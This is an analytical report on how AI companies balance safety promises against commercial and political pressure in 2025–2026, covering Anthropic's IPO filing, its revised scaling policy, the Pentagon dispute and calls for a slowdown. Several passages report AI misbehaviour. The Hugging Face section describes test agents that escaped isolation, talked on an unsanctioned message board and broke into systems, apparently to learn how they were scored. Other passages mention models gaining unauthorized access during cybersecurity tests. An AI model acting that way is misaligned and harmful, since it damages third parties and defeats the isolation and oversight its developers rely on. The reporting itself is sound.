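
On the first point, Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. In that case, the cost would fall on the victims or on taxpayers as well as on shareholders.

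Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The objection is a little unfair, because Anthropic also discusses surveillance by authoritarian governments and the danger that AI will concentrate wealth and power. But Chakravorti is right that a prospectus describes risks in terms of harm to the company and its investors. When Anthropic warns that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it lists the consequences as "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage to its business.

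### What safety could cost shareholders

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must weigh their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against the long-term benefit of humanity. It thus openly acknowledges that shareholders' interests might not come first. OpenAI made a stronger promise in 2019, when it put its Charter ahead of investors' returns. Anthropic promises only to "balance" the interests, which leaves open which would take priority in a particular case.

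The filing gives one clear example of a refusal that could cost Anthropic money. The company would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the resulting court cases end, and warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases.

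This is good evidence for the trade-off claim, but only for one kind of safety, because a company can restrict how customers use a model without slowing work on the next one.

Anthropic is much less forthcoming about slowing down. It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. An obvious response would be to hold a model back until the safety work caught up. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

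Amodei had recently published an essay in favor of an industry slowdown. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't take the other steps unless the rest of the industry does too. He also says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If he reads the filing correctly, Anthropic has made the race claim to investors under threat of legal liability. That makes it more likely the company believes the claim, though it doesn't make the claim true.

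Anthropic's contracts give it another reason not to delay releasing a model. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. If it held back a model for a month of further testing, it would still have to pay for its computers. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could probably afford a short delay. Whether it could afford a long one depends on how many customers would wait.

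### Who would decide

Anthropic's main protection against shareholder pressure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the cover of the S-1, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board.

The trust has limited control over Anthropic's board. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders choose another three, and the founders control 50.1% of that vote. The trust helps nominate the seventh, who could break a tie, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can't determine everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of directors.

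In practice, the founders would have the most say in a conflict between safety and profit. That protects Anthropic from ordinary investors who want faster releases, but it gives outsiders little protection if the founders decide the company has to keep up with competitors. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price but doesn't remove it, since a higher price would also mean larger donations.

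Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The few other listed public benefit corporations are no guide, because they are much smaller and sell things like eyeglasses and insurance.

OpenAI also took a step toward selling shares by submitting an S-1 to the SEC in June 2026, but it said it hadn't decided on timing, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The submission was confidential, so outsiders can't see how OpenAI describes these conflicts to investors in it.

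### Boasts, warnings and the law

Executives have more freedom when they speak to investors than when they write to them in filings. Safety barely came up on Microsoft's call with analysts about the new Bing in February 2023. The study of 10-K filings covered ten large technology companies, including Microsoft, and most of them listed legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks from AI in their reports for 2024.

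This contrast probably reflects the difference in format more than a change in anyone's views. Executives on a call choose what to emphasize, and analysts ask about what they expect to move the share price, whereas a company has to cover the dangers in a filing whether or not anyone asks. However, one product launch is weak evidence, and it came two years before those filings. A better comparison would apply the same codebook to a company's earnings calls and filings from the same quarter.

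Enforcement has focused on exaggerated claims about AI. The SEC charged Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, over misleading statements about its AI product, and other AI-washing cases have ended in fines. Shareholders have also sued companies for failing to warn them adequately about the risks of using AI. Companies have reason to take SEC enforcement seriously, since the agency brought 583 actions of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year, with $8.2 billion in financial remedies.

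A company that exaggerated the dangers of its technology would be much harder to punish. Nobody can easily prove that AI could not pose an existential risk, and a shareholder would struggle to show that too much caution had caused a loss. The law therefore restrains ordinary hype more than it restrains the "doomsday hype" that critics accuse AI companies of.

### Real concern or legal habit?

The website The State of AI describes the prospectus as a turning point. It argues that for five years, talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors, whereas risk factors are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock. This argument is persuasive for statements of fact, such as the four models' break-ins, but less so for general warnings, since a company takes on more legal risk by omitting a danger than by including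 it.

Earlier research also suggests that companies pay attention to regulators when deciding what to disclose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite studies showing that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened. Companies also wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, although researchers disagree about whether those disclosures improved in quality. The sudden rise in AI warnings after 2022 followed the release of ChatGPT and overlapped with the SEC's statements on AI-washing, so it could reflect new dangers, new pressure or companies copying one another.

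As a rough test, a risk warning is informative if no other company could use it word for word. Meta's statement that "there can be no assurance" AI will improve its products fails, as do most warnings from companies that only use AI. Anthropic's account of a model changing settings on someone else's computer is specific enough to pass. An informative warning doesn't show that a company is concerned about the risk, though, because even an unconcerned company could be sued for hiding such an incident.

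Amodei has been more alarming about extinction in public than Anthropic was in its prospectus. This counts somewhat against the claim that the company's leaders warn about catastrophe mainly to attract investors, since a prospectus would be a natural place for their most vivid warnings. The evidence is limited because lawyers tone down most things and investors had already heard Amodei's stronger warnings.

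The timing of other statements fits the marketing claim better. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs within the same two weeks in June 2026. But the timing could be a coincidence, since these companies publish something most weeks, and calling for a slowdown is an odd way to promote a business that depends on rapid growth.

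The disclosed risks did not deter investors. On November 18, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, and the shares jumped when trading began, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Supporters of the marketing claim could say that the warnings made Anthropic's technology sound powerful, and supporters of the safety-pays claim could say that buyers valued its caution. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter was almost $17 billion. Even an investor who fully believed the extinction warnings had little reason to avoid the shares, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

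## Commercial pressure on safety promises, January 2025 to August 2026

Executives can write more freely in essays and op-eds than in securities filings. Pérez-Urbina used such texts to study how AI leaders' public attitudes changed between 2017 and 2025. The sample has two texts by each of seven people: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

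Pérez-Urbina looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and labeled each sentence that expressed or contradicted it. Some labels cover beliefs, such as the belief that technology will bring a near-utopia. Others cover responses to worries about AI, such as dismissing them or proposing a technical fix. The most forceful labels count double. Adding up the labels per 1,000 words gives each text a total for trust in technology (*P*) and a total against it (*A*), which produce two scores:

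$$\text{Adherence} = P - A \qquad\qquad \text{Balance} = \frac{\min(P, A)}{P + A}$$

Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first. That is three and two per 1,000 words. The first kind counts double, so together they score 8 points. If the writer's responses to worries add 2 points, *P* is 10. If *A* is 5, Adherence is 5 and Balance is 0.33, on a scale from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (evenly split).

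Adherence rose from the earlier text to the later one for five of the seven people, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai's 2020 op-ed supporting AI regulation was slightly critical of trust in technology, while his 2025 post about the Paris summit was strongly favorable. Suleyman was the only one whose Adherence fell after ChatGPT's release. The most extreme scores in both directions date from late 2023 onward, which Pérez-Urbina describes as polarization.

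The evidence for this is thin. One person designed the labels, set their weights and coded every text, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. With only two texts per person, a change in score may reflect only the occasion, as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges. Ten of the 14 texts date from after ChatGPT's release, so most of the extreme scores would probably fall in that period anyway. Four of the five texts most dismissive of worries are from after the release, but three or four would be expected by chance.

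The scores also measure trust in technology, which is different from putting profit before safety. For example, promising better filters against requests for weapons would raise a text's Adherence because filters are a technical fix, while calling for stricter laws would lower it.

Amodei's 2023 speech about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the text most critical of trust in technology. Pérez-Urbina names the policy as a promise that people should check against the company's actions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

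### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

People who say that profit is displacing safety could mean that companies are doing less safety work, that their promises are less binding, or that their other work is growing faster than their safety work. Any of these can be true without the others, and Anthropic's revision mainly concerns its promises.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It originally consisted of "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24.

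| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable | Some steps whatever rivals do, plus recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Models that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
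| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | At minimum, security that would stop theft by hostile states | Ambitious security projects, with protection against states as a recommendation for the industry |
| Existing safeguards against weapons misuse | Required | Kept or improved |
| Reporting | Key documents on testing and release | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

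Anthropic's main reason for the revision was the race claim. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. But it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company was acting on a forecast about its rivals, so the revision isn't evidence that a careful developer had fallen behind.

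Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in an accompanying post. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Testing was also inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't finish before more powerful models were available. This problem is partly a result of competition, since the studies would be more useful if companies released models less often.

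Anthropic also made the trade-off claim fairly directly in the policy, writing that its safety goals sometimes require sacrifices and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Journalists mostly treated the change as a broken promise. Futurism reported that Anthropic had dropped its "core safety commitment" and might be following its rivals' path. It also quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". A post on an effective altruism forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, had made a similar complaint in May 2025.

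The old promise was weaker than it looked, however. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that from the second version of the policy onward, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic's starting point has changed from strong safeguards that it might relax if others were careless to weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

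Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They think it is better to be honest about promises the company wouldn't have kept. But they also see value in the old promise, because breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic and a pause would have been a convincing signal to governments that the danger was serious. A report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway would alarm people much less.

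The revision made Anthropic's promises less binding, but it isn't evidence that the company did less safety work, since the existing safeguards stayed in place and Anthropic agreed to publish more. A reduction in safety work would become visible only when Anthropic built a model that the old policy would have stopped.

Anthropic's new policy also matters for the race to the top. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that now have them. This is some of the best evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices, although copying a policy is easier than copying safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will now copy Anthropic's retreat. Anthropic also promises in the new policy to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, which limits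 this version of the race to the top to precautions that aren't much more expensive.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a convincing commitment makes competitors slow down. Anthropic's promise to pause was the closest any leading developer came to such a commitment. But Williams and Freund already thought that Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise, and if competitors thought so too, it gave them no reason to slow down. Frequent revisions also make Anthropic's promises harder to believe. According to the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised the policy four more times by July 8.

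### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has an escape clause similar to the one in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI wrote when it announced the update that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded. Making the adjustment secretly would breach the policy, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

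Another change to the framework also made OpenAI's safety promises less binding. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI made its mandatory tests of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy voluntary. The change doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped running them.

The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4, which are more direct evidence of reduced safety work. Shorter reviews could mean that testers miss more, or that software now does in hours what people used to do in weeks, and the new framework does combine automated tests with in-depth reviews. Dates alone can't show which explanation is right. A list of the tests OpenAI ran on each model and the serious problems users found only after release would be much more informative.

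Campaigners combine many such changes into one story about broken promises. *Artificial Guarantees*, a web page by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, compares what company leaders said with what they later did. For example, it contrasts Anthropic's reported promise not to advance the state of the art with the company's boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its competitors. If the promise was as firm as ControlAI presents it, that is a clear inconsistency. Other entries are less convincing. Altman once said that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us" and later described more modest fears, but people can change their minds about a danger without breaking a promise.

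### Pressure, resignations and head counts

In February 2026, about a week before Anthropic revised its policy, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," and added that Anthropic made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the interview in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, whose headline includes the claim that Amodei "admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits".

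Anthropic wasn't about to close when Amodei spoke of the pressure "to survive economically". It had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and its revenue was running at $14 billion a year after growing tenfold in each of the previous three years. The pressure he described came from trying to continue that growth, and from investors who were still waiting for AI companies to make a profit. He had said earlier that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company".

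His remarks are evidence that the chief executive of a safety-focused company feels a trade-off, but they don't show whether he responded by reducing safety work or weakening promises. They were also a little flattering to Anthropic, since he said in the same sentence that it did more on safety than other companies.

That month journalists were also writing about a series of departures. Memorandum, a newsletter, listed several under the heading "The safety brain drain":

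- Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about global risks.
- Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in a *New York Times* op-ed that criticized the company's plans for advertising.
- OpenAI dismissed a vice president who had disagreed with colleagues about an "adult mode".
- OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

Tech Brew (2026) also included two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI among the departures it discussed. It concluded that the departures pointed to "a bigger ethical problem" in balancing users' safety against technical progress and the need for revenue.

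The departures don't all support that conclusion. Hitzig's complaint was about how OpenAI makes money, but the xAI founders posted friendly farewells, and Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Disbanding a team might reduce safety work or move it elsewhere in the company. To tell which, one would need to know what the team's members did next and whether anyone took over their projects.

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to measure the imbalance by counting staff. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. In the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) compared the investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" and called the result a "rough estimate".

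Mentat notes that nobody disclosed the counting method or defined a safety role. Someone who studies how to control future models clearly has one, but a lawyer who writes usage rules or an engineer who spends half the week making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. A broader definition could easily double the figure. Companies also vary widely around the average. Earlier reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

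The estimate shows that safety specialists were a small minority in March 2026, but one count can't show a decline. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees, 200 of them in safety, hires another 4,000, including 100 for safety. The share of safety staff falls from 5% to less than 4%, although their number rises by half. This could soon happen at OpenAI, which reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its share of safety staff fell because other teams grew faster, that would not by itself mean less safety work.

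*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures the share of each company's publications that are about safety. It used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. This method can show a trend, but it probably overstates the share of effort that goes to safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods for improving models secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research. Spending on safety staff and computing power, reported in the same way every year, would be a better measure than either.

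### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was losing a major customer, the US military, because it refused to remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*).

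The dispute doesn't fit well with the narrative that companies give up safety for money, because this company gave up money for a restriction it considered important. The pressure also came from a government customer, whereas people who tell that story usually blame investors and competitors, and often look to governments for protection.

One plausible explanation for Anthropic's behavior that week is that it had less to lose by refusing certain military uses than by pausing development. The refusal lost it some contracts, whereas a pause might have lost it its place among the leading developers. A company can sincerely care about safety and still act on that concern only when it can bear the losses.

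Anthropic's stand was also fairly narrow. The company was willing to work with the military, and *The Washington Post* reported that a targeting system that used its model Claude helped identify and prioritize targets during American operations in Iran.

The dispute gives mixed evidence on the race claim. Competitors took the business. OpenAI made its deal at once, and in late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from getting advanced AI on the terms it wanted. But Anthropic kept its position in the industry. By early March its revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year, up 36% in two weeks.

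Goldman attributes that growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding models, which customers might have bought anyway, so it doesn't prove that the refusal increased sales. A survey of new customers would be better evidence, as would a comparison of sales in markets where the dispute was and wasn't well known. The courts also limited the damage for a while. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #162*, federal judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favor on March 26, with a "scathing opinion".

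Goldman concluded instead that, with little regulation, safety depended partly on cooperation between companies whose leaders despised each other. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and Altman had recently accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, such enmity makes a race more dangerous.

### Musk v. OpenAI

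Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI's nonprofit mission, argued that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed it. The trial gave journalists an almost ideal profit-versus-safety story, with founders, a broken promise and very large sums of money. Brockman acknowledged in court that he had supported the original promise to work free from the need for financial returns, and that his stake in the company might now be worth close to $30 billion.

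Axios treated the trial and the Pentagon deals as signs that AI's founding principles were "giving way to an arms race for market share". But Axios reported in the same article that Altman and Musk had started OpenAI largely to develop artificial general intelligence before Google did. If so, OpenAI was in a race from the beginning, and the amount of money involved is what changed. Axios also pointed out that Musk was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit competitor.

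The trial dealt less with safety than much of the public argument around it did. Musk said repeatedly during his first two days of testimony that he feared AI could kill everyone. On the third day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers stopped this line of argument because catastrophe and extinction were outside the scope of the case. She also told the lawyers that many people might not want to put humanity's future "in Mr. Musk's hands".

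The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It was never going to decide whether the pursuit of profit had made OpenAI's models more dangerous, and neither side can fairly cite the verdict as support for its view of AI safety. The trial's lasting value is the sworn testimony about how OpenAI's leaders treated each other and the board.

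### The race with China

In the company version of the race claim, developers compete for customers, and a government could in principle make them all slow down. In the national version, which JD Vance relied on in his Paris speech, the United States is racing China, and the government is itself a competitor. A law that binds every American developer would solve the first problem but, for people who believe the national version, make the second one worse.

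Internet Governance Project (2026) describes how the two stories came into conflict in the summer of 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In the order, he praised light regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban on June 30.

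A company lost the use of its best products for 18 days, and neither a competitor nor its own caution was the cause. The conflict was between the company's revenue and concerns about national security and control over risky models, whereas the usual story sets profit and the AI race against safety.

Chinese developers were releasing powerful open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 16, and American businesses were adopting some of the cheaper ones. Executives from Anthropic and OpenAI responded by privately warning officials that Chinese firms were illicitly copying the abilities of the American companies' models by training on their outputs, a technique called distillation. If the warnings were right, restricting those firms would protect national security. It would also remove some of the American companies' low-priced competition.

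On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter arguing that restrictions on open-weight models would harm American leadership. More than 100 companies signed, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic didn't. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells chips to people who run open models as well as to companies that keep theirs closed. Both camps cited the race with China to support opposite policies.

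Two days later, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the danger that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They didn't ask their own employers to slow down alone, which suggests they accepted at least part of the race claim.

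The Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's position incoherent, arguing that the company supports global cooperation, which would have to include China, while also wanting to deny China advanced chips. That is too harsh. Countries can restrict exports to a rival and negotiate with it at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, and a country might even bargain better from a stronger position. The more serious difficulty is that Chinese leaders may suspect an American proposal to slow down is meant to preserve an American lead.

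The Internet Governance Project promotes its own view that AI is an ordinary part of a global digital market and that fears of extinction and talk of a national race are both overblown. Its chronology is still a useful corrective to treating every dispute as one between profit and safety. A person may want fast development for the sake of national power, with very little concern for company profits, or may want government control of AI more out of worry about China than about accidents.

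### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most arguments about safety promises concerned harm that hadn't happened yet, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

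The break-in gave the public argument a real victim, an identified developer and an outside investigation, which it had mostly lacked. It also made the marketing claim harder to apply, because an attack by a company's own agents advertises their skill but also gives customers a reason to worry about their own systems and gives the victim a reason to sue.

The break-in is less clearly a case of profit over safety. Skipping tests to launch sooner would be one, but these agents escaped during a test of dangerous abilities, which is itself safety work. Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, so the problem wasn't confined to one careless company. The profit explanation would require evidence that OpenAI knew its test environment was poorly isolated and decided that fixing it would take too long or cost too much.

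OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which presents it mainly as a sign of what advanced AI might do. It was also a failure of OpenAI's own precautions, since the agents were supposed to be isolated. Internal messages about the test's design could show whether anyone at OpenAI foresaw the attack and what they decided to do.

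## Company leaders call for a slowdown, September to December 2026

The leading AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down a few months before the calls that made headlines. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic proposed a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together. Quartz (2026) quoted the company as wanting the world "to have the option", which is much less than asking for a pause. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". On September 6, Sloan (2026) quoted him in *Pacing consensus* as a sign that the industry was coming to agree on a slowdown.

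### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at Anthropic and OpenAI for a total of three years. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's posts make the race claim but not the trade-off claim, and they don't mention profit, revenue or investors. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. That kind of pressure comes from distrust of rivals and would exist even if Anthropic had no shareholders.

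Coxon also anticipated the marketing claim, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. He thought the break-in at Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more realistic, but that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have started to vest two months later, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". His resignation is therefore good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that competition had already made Anthropic less careful.

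Others had said much the same before, to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with Jan Leike's in May 2024 (6.1 million) and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 (about 1 million). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count for Coxon's post at 169 million by September 13.

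Part of the explanation may be that the public had already turned against the industry for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity rates. Lichtenberg also points to research on cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Leike was.

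Support from colleagues is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him.

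### What Amodei proposed

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on his personal website. He argued that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had long thought careful development was enough, and he named two things that had changed his mind.

One was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* later supported this, estimating that his company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

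The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei thought the damage had been small only because the agents weren't very capable. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models.
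2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic made commitments only to the evaluators. It promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei also wanted a narrow exemption from US antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety without legal risk.

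The plan did not require Anthropic to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they needed "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone who believes the race claim would propose this, but so would a market leader that wanted to stay ahead.

Evaluators can observe a company but can't stop it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf objected in a September 17 newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. Mills adds that some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its funders, and that it is getting harder to see how models reach their answers.

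Still, outside evaluators would fix a weakness in Anthropic's reports on its own models. The reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Independent observers in a company's offices could also make its later promises more believable, because the company would find it harder to break one unnoticed.

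### Rivals agreed and the White House refused

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Wheatley (2026) called the exchange a rare moment of public agreement between three fierce competitors.

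Altman's reply included one promise that outsiders could check, while Musk's included none. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) complained on September 17 that neither man had defended the idea since President Trump rejected it.

OpenAI did take a more substantial step that month. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press (AP) that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The AP article, which ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also reported that OpenAI had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. If OpenAI stopped before its rivals had agreed to, this counts against the race claim, but how much depends on how long the pause lasted, because a lab can stop training for a few weeks without rivals overtaking it. OpenAI may also have been reacting more to its own security failures than to Amodei.

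Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work when its chief executive called on the industry to do so. *The Wall Street Journal* pointed this out, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said pacing would give China an advantage. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic."

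Trump and Sacks made different arguments. Trump relied mainly on the national version of the race claim, and a slowdown could help China even if Amodei was sincere. Sacks questioned the companies' motives, and he could be right even if China gained nothing from a slowdown. Neither argument is directly relevant to whether AI could escape human control.

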